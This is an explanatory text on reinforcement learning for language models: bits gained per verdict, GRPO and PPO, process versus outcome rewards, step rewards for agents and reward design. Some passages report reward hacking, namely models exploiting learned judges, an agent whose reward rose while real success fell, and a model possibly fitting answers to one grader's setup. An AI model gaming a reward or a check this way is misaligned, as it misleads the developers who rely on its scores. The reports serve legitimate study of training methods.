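To surpass its teacher, a system needs another signal of which new behaviour is better. In Dreamer 4, this signal is the predicted reward, which lets the policy outperform the players in its recordings. In AlphaZero, the search is the teacher, but it improves whenever the network does, and the results of real games show whether the new moves win.

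## How much can be learned from one bit per attempt?

A teacher's scores for every token contain far more information than a checker's verdict on the final answer. Information theory measures information in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

### Labels and verdicts

Suppose a learner gives the right answer to a question with probability p, its pass rate. If it then sees a label, meaning the right answer itself, it gains

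$$-\log_2 p$$

bits. A label therefore reveals more when the learner thought the right answer was unlikely. If the learner gets only a verdict of right or wrong on its own answer, it gains on average at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The first term is the information in a success multiplied by how often successes happen, and the second is the same for failures.

| Pass rate | Bits from a label | Bits from a verdict, at most |
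|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 1 in 1,048,576 (the 20-digit lock) | 20 | 0.00002 |

A correct guess at the lock reveals all 20 digits, just as a label would, but almost every guess is wrong, and a wrong guess rules out only one of about a million codes. At an average of 0.00002 bits per attempt, a learner needs about a million attempts to collect 20 bits, which is also how many random guessing takes on average.

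Averaged over all the answers that might have been right, a label is at least as informative as a verdict, since anyone who knows the right answer can work out the verdict. The formulas can misleadingly give the verdict more bits when the pass rate is above 50%. At 99%, for example, they give 0.01 bits for a label and up to 0.08 for a verdict. The two figures measure different things, because the label formula describes one label that the learner mostly expected, while H(p) is an average that includes rare, surprising failures.

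*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, describes a small test in which a neural network had to memorise one number out of N. With labels, it needed 2 attempts for any N. With only right-or-wrong verdicts, it needed 19 attempts for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500. If each verdict provided a full bit, about seven attempts would have been enough for N = 100. At 0.08 bits each, the network would need about 80, which is much closer to the result. "One bit per attempt" therefore overstates how much a network learns when successes are rare.

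Developers usually sample several attempts per problem. Eight independent attempts yield up to 8 bits at a pass rate of 50%, but only up to 0.65 bits at 1%. *sft v rl* (2025) gives a lower limit of log₂(K + 1) bits for K attempts, or 3.2 bits for eight. That is enough to record how many attempts succeeded, but a policy gradient also uses which ones succeeded, so 8 bits is the safer upper limit.

The same post considers a popular alternative, in which developers keep a model's successful attempts and train it to reproduce them token by token. The model wrote every token itself, so the only new information is that these attempts passed. That is again about one bit per attempt, even though the method looks like training on labels. If it works less well than a policy gradient, that isn't evidence that extra information is useless, because the method didn't supply any.

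### Why tasks near a 50% pass rate teach most

H(p) is highest at p = 0.5. A chess program that wins 99% of its games against a weak opponent gets at most about 8 bits from 100 results, while an equal opponent would give it up to 100. This is another way to see why self-play works so well, since a copy of the program is always an equal opponent.

Developers of language models have to find well-matched problems instead. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba's Qwen team prioritized prompts where the scores of the model's responses varied most. For a right-or-wrong score with success rate p, the variance is p(1 − p), which is also highest at 50%. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to ten pretrained models and found that it failed when the problems were badly matched to a model's ability.

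Most of the training needed to reach a useful pass rate can happen while the model succeeds so rarely that verdicts provide almost no information. Suppose a model starts at 1 success in 100,000 attempts, and each tenfold improvement takes the same amount of computation. Reaching 100% takes five tenfold improvements, and the first three only bring the pass rate to 1%. Pretraining is a much better way to get to 1%, because labels are most informative when the model is usually wrong.

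But developers sometimes need to train a model on tasks that aren't the most informative. A model that has to succeed 99.9% of the time may need practice on tasks it already passes 99% of the time, even though each attempt yields at most 0.08 bits.

### One verdict for thousands of tokens

A language model has to write a whole attempt before it gets a verdict, so long attempts greatly increase pretraining's advantage. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the size of this effect in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

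Picking one token out of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11, and a model that also understands the preceding text gains about 3 bits from each new token for most of pretraining. As a rough check, Ord divides the estimated capacity of GPT-4, about 30 trillion bits, by its roughly 10 trillion training tokens, which also gives about 3 bits per token.

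In reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's R1 model used about 12,000 tokens for each AIME problem, and an updated version used 23,000. A single verdict on each attempt therefore provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that a model writes about a million tokens per attempt, which gives less than 1 bit per million tokens. By these figures, pretraining offers at least 30,000 times as much information per token as reinforcement learning on mathematics, and at least 3 million times as much as reinforcement learning on the longer tasks.

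Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies the same count to whole training runs. Training on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each yields at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million attempts, so its rewards supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or less than 700 kilobytes.

If verdicts contain so little information, a model shouldn't need many adjustable parameters to learn from them. Thinking Machines, an AI company, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by freezing its 8 billion parameters and training only an *adapter*, a set of small matrices added to the existing ones. With a reward for correct answers, an adapter of about 3 million parameters learned as well as the full model. When the researchers instead trained models on large collections of written examples, which contain more information, the smallest adapters ran out of capacity and fell behind.

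Ord treats these numbers as upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Partial credit could raise the limit for reinforcement learning, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. Bits also vary in value, because whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment rarely matters.

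A low yield also doesn't imply that progress slows down. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computation per bit as pretraining, every improvement would take 10,000 times as much computation, but the difficulty of the tenth improvement relative to the first would be no greater than in pretraining. It is a more serious problem if attempts get longer. If a model's attempts lengthen from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens as it moves on to harder tasks, each verdict takes at least ten times as much computation as before.

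### Thirteen parameters

The bit count suggests that reinforcement learning should change a model very little, yet small changes can apparently have large effects. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, shrank the adapter until almost nothing was left of it. They changed each of the model's weight matrices W to

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + A\,(v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u)\,B$$

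A and B come from W and capture its most important directions, while the matrices P are random. All of these stay fixed. Training changes only the numbers v, which many matrices can share. The best-known run trained 13 of these numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

The model was the instruction-tuned, 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, tested on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. With 13 trained parameters, it scored 91% after reinforcement learning and 83% after supervised training to reproduce written solutions. With 120 trained parameters, it scored 95% and 84%, respectively.

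It is unclear how much the 13 parameters improved the model, because the paper gives two starting scores, 76% in the text and 88.2% in a table of results. Morris and colleagues took the table's figure from Zeng and colleagues, who measured it on the purely pretrained model, not the instruction-trained one. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives a third figure, for the instruction-trained model, which is as high as the score after the 13-parameter training.

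| Model | Who reports it | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-trained, before the experiment | Morris and colleagues, in the text | 76% |
| Pretrained only | Zeng and colleagues | 88.2% |
| Instruction-trained, before the experiment | *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* | 91.6% |
| Instruction-trained, with 13 trained parameters | Morris and colleagues, in the text | 91% |

The gain is therefore 15 points, about 3 points, or zero, depending on which starting score is used. Scores on such tests depend on the prompt and on how the checker reads an answer, so the same model could plausibly score 76% in one setup and 91.6% in another. In that case, much of the training may have taught the model to present its answers to suit this setup.

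The gap between reinforcement learning and supervised training is better evidence, because both started from the same model and used the same test. But the supervised runs used solutions the model hadn't written, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on the model's own outputs might give different results.

The results also depend on the model. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they hardly improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. Thinking Machines chose Llama for its main reinforcement learning tests because Qwen's pretraining data was known to help with mathematics. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) notes that results from reinforcement learning on very little data often don't carry over between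 model families.

### Why a few bits can go a long way

The GSM8K run made three passes through about 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, so it produced about 90,000 one-bit verdicts. The final change to the model fits into 208 bits, so there were plenty of verdicts for a change that small.

The change could be small because the model already knew a great deal. One bit is enough to tell someone who speaks English and French which language to use, but not to teach them either language. Morris and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model already had the knowledge to solve the problems and only needed a different style, such as writing longer solutions.

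They also hypothesize that supervised training did worse because it used some of the adapter's capacity for irrelevant details. A written solution contains names, phrasing and layout as well as reasoning, and nothing in it marks which of these matter. A verdict depends only on whether the answer was right. Over many attempts, features unrelated to success appear about equally often in correct and incorrect solutions, so their effects cancel out.

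A broader version of the hypothesis is that reinforcement learning provides few bits, but they concern exactly what the developer wants, while most of the bits in pretraining concern details of text that are irrelevant to any particular task. This would explain why a pretrained model can improve noticeably within tens of updates, while programs that learn Atari games from scratch need enormous amounts of play. The Atari programs have to learn everything from the reward, including how to interpret the screen.

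This remains a hypothesis, and dense signals are not always too cluttered for a tiny adapter to learn from. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained similar adapters for a model with 4 billion parameters. In mathematics, adapters trained by distillation, using a teacher's token-by-token scores on the student's own attempts, earned about 10% more reward than adapters trained directly by reinforcement learning for the same number of steps.

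So the number of bits alone doesn't explain why Morris and colleagues' supervised runs did badly. The source of the text probably matters, because a student corrected on its own attempts doesn't have to learn someone else's phrasing. But the result also supports the idea that relevance matters, since the teacher had first learned from a reward for correct answers.

### What the count limits

The bit count limits learning when the learner can't work out the material for itself, as with a lock's code, an arbitrary number or the vocabulary of an unfamiliar language. A thousand pass-or-fail verdicts can convey at most a thousand bits of such material, whatever the training method.

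Even one bit of reward per attempt can greatly change a model's behaviour and raise its score. A habit of checking answers takes few bits to switch on, but it can affect every problem the model solves. When Zeng and colleagues trained a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on about 8,000 mathematics problems with a reward only for correct answers, the share of its responses showing verification and backtracking rose from almost 0% to about 50%. Its average score across several mathematics tests rose from 27.6% to 49.6%.

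The count also assumes that the verdict is the learner's only outside information. But AlphaZero also learned from its search, which used the rules of the game. An agent that looks up a fact, uses it in its answer and succeeds can likewise learn the fact, because training reinforces the answer that contains it.

A small number of bits can even be an advantage. An update that takes only a few bits to describe has no room to memorise thousands of separate answers, so good results on the training problems are likely to carry over to new ones. Zhu and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. With a chosen level of confidence 1 − δ, accuracy on new problems is below average accuracy on the training problems by no more than

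$$\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here C is the size of the update in bits, m the number of training problems and n the number of attempts per problem. For an update of 5,000 bits, 456,285 problems and 64 attempts at each, the largest possible drop at 95% confidence is about 7 percentage points. The accuracy that Zhu and colleagues could guarantee was 6 to 11 points below what their models achieved in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guarantee covers only new problems of the same kind as the training problems.

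### Do fewer bits mean narrower skills?

Ord is most concerned about performance on other kinds of problems. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody specifically chose, so a model that improved at one thing usually improved at many others. Ord guesses that reinforcement learning can still produce great depth in the skills developers target, but that models will gain fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere.

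In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, with about 1.6 million attempts per model. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tests in other subjects, one model improved while the other got worse. A second Qwen run with 5,000 programming problems added did better at programming, but not at everything else.

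This fits Ord's prediction that gains will concentrate in the targeted subjects, but it doesn't show that the small number of bits is the cause. Cheng and colleagues also trained both models to imitate 40,000 mathematics solutions, which supply far more bits per example, and this generally damaged other skills more. The Gemma model got worse on every test outside mathematics, perhaps because a larger Qwen model had written the solutions. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved a more balanced mix of skills than supervised training did, though it produced only limited gains in other areas.

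The range of subjects in the training data therefore seems to matter more than the number of bits. The comparison with supervised training also depends on how long the training lasts. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reproduced an earlier finding that supervised training on mathematics helps little in other subjects, but got a different result with longer training.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model favour some strategies and suppress others, which would explain both the gains and the losses. On 240 questions, the average number of different strategies the Qwen model used per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. In one programming problem, the original model used three strategies in 16 attempts, while the trained model used the same one every time. Choosing among a few strategies takes only a few bits, but the preference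 can spread to any task the model treats as similar. Performance then improves on tasks where the favoured strategy works and falls on tasks that need a suppressed one.

Training on mathematics, for example, raised the Qwen model's pass rate on a planning task called BoxNet from 3.8% to 9.9%, although the training set contained no such tasks. The Gemma model's pass rate on BoxNet fell.

None of these experiments tests Ord's prediction directly. A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one with further pretraining and one with reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each, and compare them in subjects that neither training had targeted.

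## Should a language model be rewarded for the answer or for each step?

When a language model solves a mathematics problem in ten steps, its developers can score only the final answer (an outcome reward) or each of the ten steps (a process reward). A program can often check the final answer with very little computation. Step scores show where a solution went wrong, but a person or another model usually has to judge each step.

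### Rewarding only the answer

Many developers use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy gradient method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt's weight depends on how its reward rᵢ compares with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight attempts receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Every token in a correct attempt then gets a weight of +1.73, and every token in an incorrect attempt gets −0.58.

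Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare results more weight. If only one of eight attempts is right, each of its tokens gets +2.65 and each token in the seven failures gets −0.38. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), compares rewards with a learned value function instead. This function is typically a second network about the same size as the language model, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token earns a reward. GRPO uses the group's average, which saves the memory and computation a second network would need. But it has no estimate of how promising a half-finished solution is, so it can't distinguish good steps from bad ones in the same attempt.

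Both methods also limit how far one round of training can move the model. If ρ is the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the model wrote it, training maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

With ε = 0.2 and A = +1.73, the token's term in the objective stops growing once the token is 20% more likely than before. GRPO also subtracts a penalty for moving too far from a reference model.

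In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning with GRPO and a learned reward model raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH.

### How to build a judge for steps

A *process reward model* is a model trained to judge the steps of a solution. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built one at OpenAI for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People marked each step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. This produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers then trained a version of GPT-4 to predict each step's label.

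The researchers chose "convincing" wrong solutions to label, meaning those with a wrong final answer but a high score from the current judge, because the judge must have scored at least one step wrongly in each. In a smaller experiment, this selection made labelling about 2.6 times as data-efficient.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes two ways to label steps without human annotators. The first is to have the model continue from a step several times and score the step by how often it reaches the right answer. If six of eight attempts succeed, the step gets 0.75. This score estimates the chance of success from that step, so a wrong step can still score well if the model usually corrects the error later. The second is to ask a language model to judge the step directly. Some judges in *ScalePRM* (2025) write a rationale before each verdict.

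A model can learn to exploit a learned judge's mistakes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore replaces the judge with programmed checks on each step, which works only if the steps have a form that a program can test. According to the same paper, it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent was correct, so developers have to estimate this from the outcome.

Developers can use a trained judge to rank complete solutions and pick the best, or to reward each step during training. *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling* (2025) tries both. A judge that works well for ranking may still work badly for training, because training, unlike ranking, changes the model and pushes it towards whatever the judge overrates.

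To rank solutions, the developer also has to combine the step scores into one number. Suppose one solution has nine steps that score 0.99 and one that scores 0.05, while another has ten steps that all score 0.88. Averaging ranks the first solution higher (0.896 to 0.88) despite its almost certain mistake, while multiplying ranks the second higher (0.28 to 0.05). Lightman's team multiplied, while *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling* averages. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) argues that averaging can hide mistakes in training too. A model that gets 99% of its steps right gets only about 37% of its 100-step solutions entirely correct.

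GRPO can use step scores too. It normalises all the step scores in the group together, and each token's weight is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. Take a group of two solutions with three steps each, where only the last step of solution A is wrong:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores for A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Judge's scores for B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
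| Weights for A | −1.54 | −2.05 | −2.22 |
| Weights for B | +1.54 | +1.02 | +0.51 |

If only the answer were rewarded, every token of A would get −1 and every token of B would get +1. The step scores penalize the mistake most, but they also heavily penalize A's two good steps because a bad score follows them. So in this form, step rewards only partly separate good steps from bad ones.

### What the early comparisons measured

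*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on GSM8K with a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with a right answer contained a wrong step. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The researchers picked one by majority vote for the first two rows below, and with a judge's help for the others.

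| Training | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the final answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for the final answer, with a judge picking solutions | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation, then reward from a judge trained on answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reward from a judge trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

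The first two rows have similar shares of wrong answers, but the model trained only on answers used flawed reasoning more often. That would matter in a tutoring program, where a right answer with a wrong explanation could mislead a student. The figures for flawed reasoning are rough. The 19.8% could range from 7.9%, if both human raters had to find a mistake, to 31.7%, if only one did.

The last two rows are more surprising, because a judge trained only on final answers was as useful as one trained on steps. Uesato and colleagues found that the verdicts of the judge trained on final answers agreed more closely with people's labels for the steps than with the answer labels it was trained on.

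*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that if the correctness of the steps almost determines whether the answer is right, then reasoning that reliably predicts the result must contain information about the steps. That condition usually holds in mathematics, but the argument is weaker for tasks where a few bad steps often do no harm. A weak model may also be unable to turn what it has learned into a sound step-by-step explanation.

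Lightman's team used the harder MATH problems and reached a more favourable conclusion about step labels. Their model trained on step labels chose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem and picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems. It did better than a model trained on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the model trained on steps was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

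The two large judges had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller judges all trained on the same ones. The judges trained with step labels did better at every amount of data. This is good evidence that step labels produce better judges. But the researchers chose not to use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so their results don't show whether step rewards also produce better solvers.

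### DeepSeek-R1 and the case against step rewards

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, with rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. R1-Zero started from a pretrained model and didn't imitate any worked solutions first. For each update, it made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. After 10,400 updates, its score on the AIME 2024 competition had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the majority answer from 16 attempts raised the score to 86.7%.

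The model's solutions also became much longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, although DeepSeek did not specifically reward any of these changes. Part of the improvement in its score came from a higher length limit. The score jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum to 65,536 tokens after about 8,200 updates. The model also started with a score of 15.6%, so training had successes to reinforce from the beginning.

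DeepSeek had tried process reward models early in the project and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons the company gave:

1. It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct.
3. A model that judges steps leads to reward hacking, and retraining the judge to prevent this complicates the whole process.

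The third reason applies to final answers as well as steps. DeepSeek chose not to use learned judges for final answers in mathematics, programming and logic because it had seen models exploit them in long training runs. The first two reasons are strongest for free-form reasoning and weaker where a task has natural steps, such as the moves of a game or the lines of a formal proof.

R1-Zero shows that a capable pretrained model can improve greatly without step rewards. Good step rewards might still have achieved the same improvement with less training.

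R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To train R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, a reward for staying in one language, and reward models that scored answers to general questions for helpfulness and safety.

### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues (2024) revived step rewards by changing what they measure. Instead of asking whether a step is correct, their method estimates how much the step changes the chance of success. It starts new attempts from different points in a solution and records how often a chosen policy μ finishes the task from each one. The reward for a step is its advantage under μ. Because the effect of adding text to a solution is certain, this is the change in value from one state to the next:

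$$r(s,a) = V^\mu(s') - V^\mu(s)$$

This is potential-based shaping with the success rate of μ as the potential. If the chance of success is 0.4 at the start and rises to 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1, the steps earn 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to the final chance minus the initial one, 0.6. The rewards for a wrong solution always add up to −0.4, because its chance of success ends at 0 whatever the values in between.

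*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that rewarding each step with its advantage under any policy μ leaves the best policy unchanged. It also proves that rewarding each step with the chance of success itself, a common alternative, can favour the wrong policy. In the example, the right solution would earn 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1 = 3.1, while a solution that stayed at 0.5 for seven steps and then gave a wrong answer would earn 3.5.

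The main drawback of rewarding each step is the extra attempts it requires. Methods like the one in *Attention as a Compass* (2025) first sample several complete solutions, then pick a few positions inside them and write two new continuations from each. The learner can use the extra text to identify which parts of a solution mattered, but the same computation could have been used for attempts at other problems.

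Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards*, avoid these extra attempts by using the model's own confidence in the known right answer *y*. The reward for a token is

$$\log p(y \mid \text{text with the token}) - \log p(y \mid \text{text before it})$$

If a token raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.4, it earns log 4, or about 1.39. Filler tokens earn roughly zero. Every token gets a score, as in on-policy distillation, but the method needs a reference answer, not a stronger teacher. The method depends on the model's confidence being a good guide to whether it is on the right track, which is doubtful for problems the model barely understands.

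### Agents: step rewards for exploring, results for learning

An agent that shops on a website or tidies a simulated house may take dozens of actions before it finds out whether it succeeded. Rewarding each step can speed up learning, but it can also lead the agent away from the real task.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) show both effects in *RSPO*, using a simulated online shop called WebShop. They trained a judge to split the final result of each recorded attempt into rewards for its individual actions, then trained an agent on those rewards alone. The share of successful purchases rose at first and then fell, while the agent's average reward kept rising.

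Their solution, reward-swap policy optimisation, uses step rewards only to collect experience:

1. A copy of the agent trains on the step rewards for three updates.
2. The copy attempts the tasks, and the program stores its attempts.
3. The program replaces the step rewards in these attempts with the real results.
4. The original agent trains on the real results for three updates, with one eighth of its data coming from the copy's most successful attempts.

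The researchers tested this with two sizes of Qwen model, on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. These are the success rates:

| Model and algorithm | ALFWorld, results only | ALFWorld, reward swap | WebShop, results only | WebShop, reward swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 69.0% | 74.7% | 65.1% | 70.6% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, PPO | 68.0% | 76.6% | 57.3% | 69.3% |
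| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 78.4% | 80.2% | 68.5% | 75.0% |
| 7 billion parameters, PPO | 80.7% | 83.1% | 70.6% | 74.0% |

Several of these gains are no larger than the differences between training runs, and each figure comes from only three runs. But the swap helped in all 12 comparisons, including those with a third algorithm.

The copy collects extra experience, which alone could explain the gains. To check this, Liu, Guo and colleagues trained the copy on real results instead of step rewards, using the smaller model on WebShop. The success rate was then 64.1%, about the same as without a copy, so the step rewards did contribute to the gains. The step rewards seem to have made the agent's experience more varied. Late in training, the ordinary agent ran into identical states 1,167 times in a fixed period, compared with 623 for the agent with the swap.

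The larger model benefited less, gaining an average of 2.4 points on ALFWorld and 4.0 on WebShop, compared with 5.3 and 8.5 for the smaller one. The researchers think a more capable model tries a wider range of plans without help. If so, step rewards for exploration may matter less as models improve, unless developers also give them harder tasks.

*Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (2026) presents another way to keep credit for individual steps from overriding the final result. Its method, TASPO, changes how much credit each action in an attempt gets but never changes the sign. For example, if a successful attempt has a weight of +1.73, a useful action might get +2.5 and a pointless one +0.5, but no action can get a negative weight. Compared with GRPO, TASPO raised average success on ALFWorld by 12.1%, 11.1% and 27.4% for three small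 Qwen models.

TASPO assigns credit using guidance from successful attempts at the same task. If no attempt has succeeded, it falls back on ordinary GRPO, so it makes better use of successes but doesn't help an agent find its first one.

### Partial credit for an answer

A designer can also give partial credit for the final answer without judging any steps. In *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed two, four, six or eight paragraphs from long documents, shuffled them, and had the model put them back in order. A perfect order earned 1. An imperfect order that used every paragraph exactly once earned the share of paragraphs in the right place, and anything else earned 0.

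Eight paragraphs can be arranged in 40,320 orders, so a random guess almost never earns a reward if only a perfect order counts. A random order places one paragraph correctly on average, so with partial credit it earns an average of 0.125. This is still an outcome reward rather than a process reward, because the score comes only once, at the end.

When Xiao and colleagues rewarded only perfect orders, a Llama model did about as well on a separate test of long texts as it had with partial credit. A Qwen model did much worse. They suspect that rare rewards made Qwen's training unstable, but they don't explain why Llama was unaffected.

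The training schedule may have reduced the need for partial credit. It began with two missing paragraphs, where the two rewards are identical because a model places either both paragraphs correctly or neither. Random guesses succeed half the time at that stage, so both models could easily start learning. As with the tiny adapters, a result from Qwen did not hold for Llama.

### How much harder is it to learn from answers alone?

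Suppose the 20-digit lock shows only the total number of correct digits after each attempt. A learner can enter any code, then flip one digit per attempt and see whether the total rises or falls. It will know the whole code after at most 21 attempts. It would need one attempt if the lock scored each digit separately, and up to about a million if the lock showed only whether the whole code was correct.

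Jia and colleagues studied rewards like this total, where the final score is the sum of hidden rewards for the steps. Their method looks for step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals, then trains a policy on them as if they were real. With N recorded attempts of H steps each, the error in estimating a policy's total reward is at most roughly

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

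Here |R| is the number of reward functions the method considers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C, which measures coverage, is the largest factor by which the policy takes any action in any state more often than the recorded attempts did.

C can be small. If the recorded attempts set the lock's digits at random and a state is the position of the next digit, C is 2, because the right policy always chooses a digit that the random one chose half the time. Comparing whole attempts would give 2²⁰. Jia's team proved that the smaller number is enough, and concluded that answer-only data isn't fundamentally much harder to learn from.

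"Not much harder" is a theorist's standard, though, and the formula allows the amount of data to grow with the cube of the number of steps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, proves that answer-only training on a chain of n steps needs more data by a factor of order n/log n, which is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The proof assumes that feedback on one step can't replace feedback on another. The two results are compatible because a factor of 21.7 is small by Jia's standard, but it could easily determine which method a developer can afford.

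Emadi proves a much larger gap, which grows exponentially. In this model, each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad early step, because both can lead to similar situations further on. If a fraction η of the signal survives each step, n attempts are enough to evaluate only the steps within a "critical horizon" of the end:

$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

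Δ² measures the strength of the signal before it fades. With Δ² = 0.2, η = 0.85 and 10,000 attempts, the horizon is about 47 steps. Ten times as many attempts would extend it by only 14 steps. Sampling many continuations from the same point doesn't solve the problem either, because their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of continuations gives at most as much information as ten independent ones.

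Emadi and Jia's team differ mainly in what they assume about coverage. Jia's guarantee is useful when C stays small, but in Emadi's setting C grows exponentially with the number of steps. Jia's team acknowledges that language models are a difficult case for the guarantee. If a state is all the text so far, the last state contains the entire attempt, so covering every state means covering every possible solution. The guarantee is then useful only if many different texts can count as the same state.

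The two results also concern different aims. Jia's team bounds the loss in total reward, while Emadi asks whether a learner can tell if a particular early step was good. If the signal from a step has almost vanished by the end, misjudging that step causes few wrong answers. This may partly explain why R1-Zero could learn from the final answers of solutions thousands of tokens long. But a misjudged step matters more when the reasoning itself must be sound, as Uesato's figures on flawed reasoning suggest.

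Developers who need feedback before the end may not have to judge every step. Emadi proves that evenly spaced checks are best if every step weakens the signal equally, and that checks should be closer together where it weakens faster. But the number of checks needed grows almost in proportion to the length of the task.

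## Why give a learner several rewards at once?

A language model can earn one point for a right answer and another for keeping its solution under 4,000 tokens. Designers combine rewards like these partly because a learner with limited time or abilities may get closer to the designer's goal if it also pursues another one. An unrelated reason is that people usually want more than one thing from the same system.

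### A limited learner may need a different reward

Satinder Singh later co-wrote *Reward is enough*, and Andrew Barto co-wrote the textbook that advises rewarding only wins. With two colleagues, they also made the case for rewarding something other than the goal. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separate two numbers that designers often treat as one. *Fitness* is a score for the agent's whole lifetime, such as how much it ate. The reward is what the agent learns from while it lives. The *optimal reward* is the one that makes the agent fittest:

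$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{e\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),\,e\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

Here e is an environment drawn from a range P, A(r) is an agent that learns from the reward r, h is its lifetime history in that environment, and F is fitness. The designer can choose fitness itself as the reward, so the optimal reward does at least as well as fitness on average, and whether it does better depends on the agent.

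One of their simulated worlds has three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent can't see a worm until it reaches it. A life lasts 10,000 steps. The agent learns a model of this world and uses it to plan, but the model is based only on the agent's current observation, so it can't keep track of which corridors are empty.

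The researchers searched for the best reward of the form

$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c\left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where φ_F is 1 when the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same state. These are averages over 200 lives:

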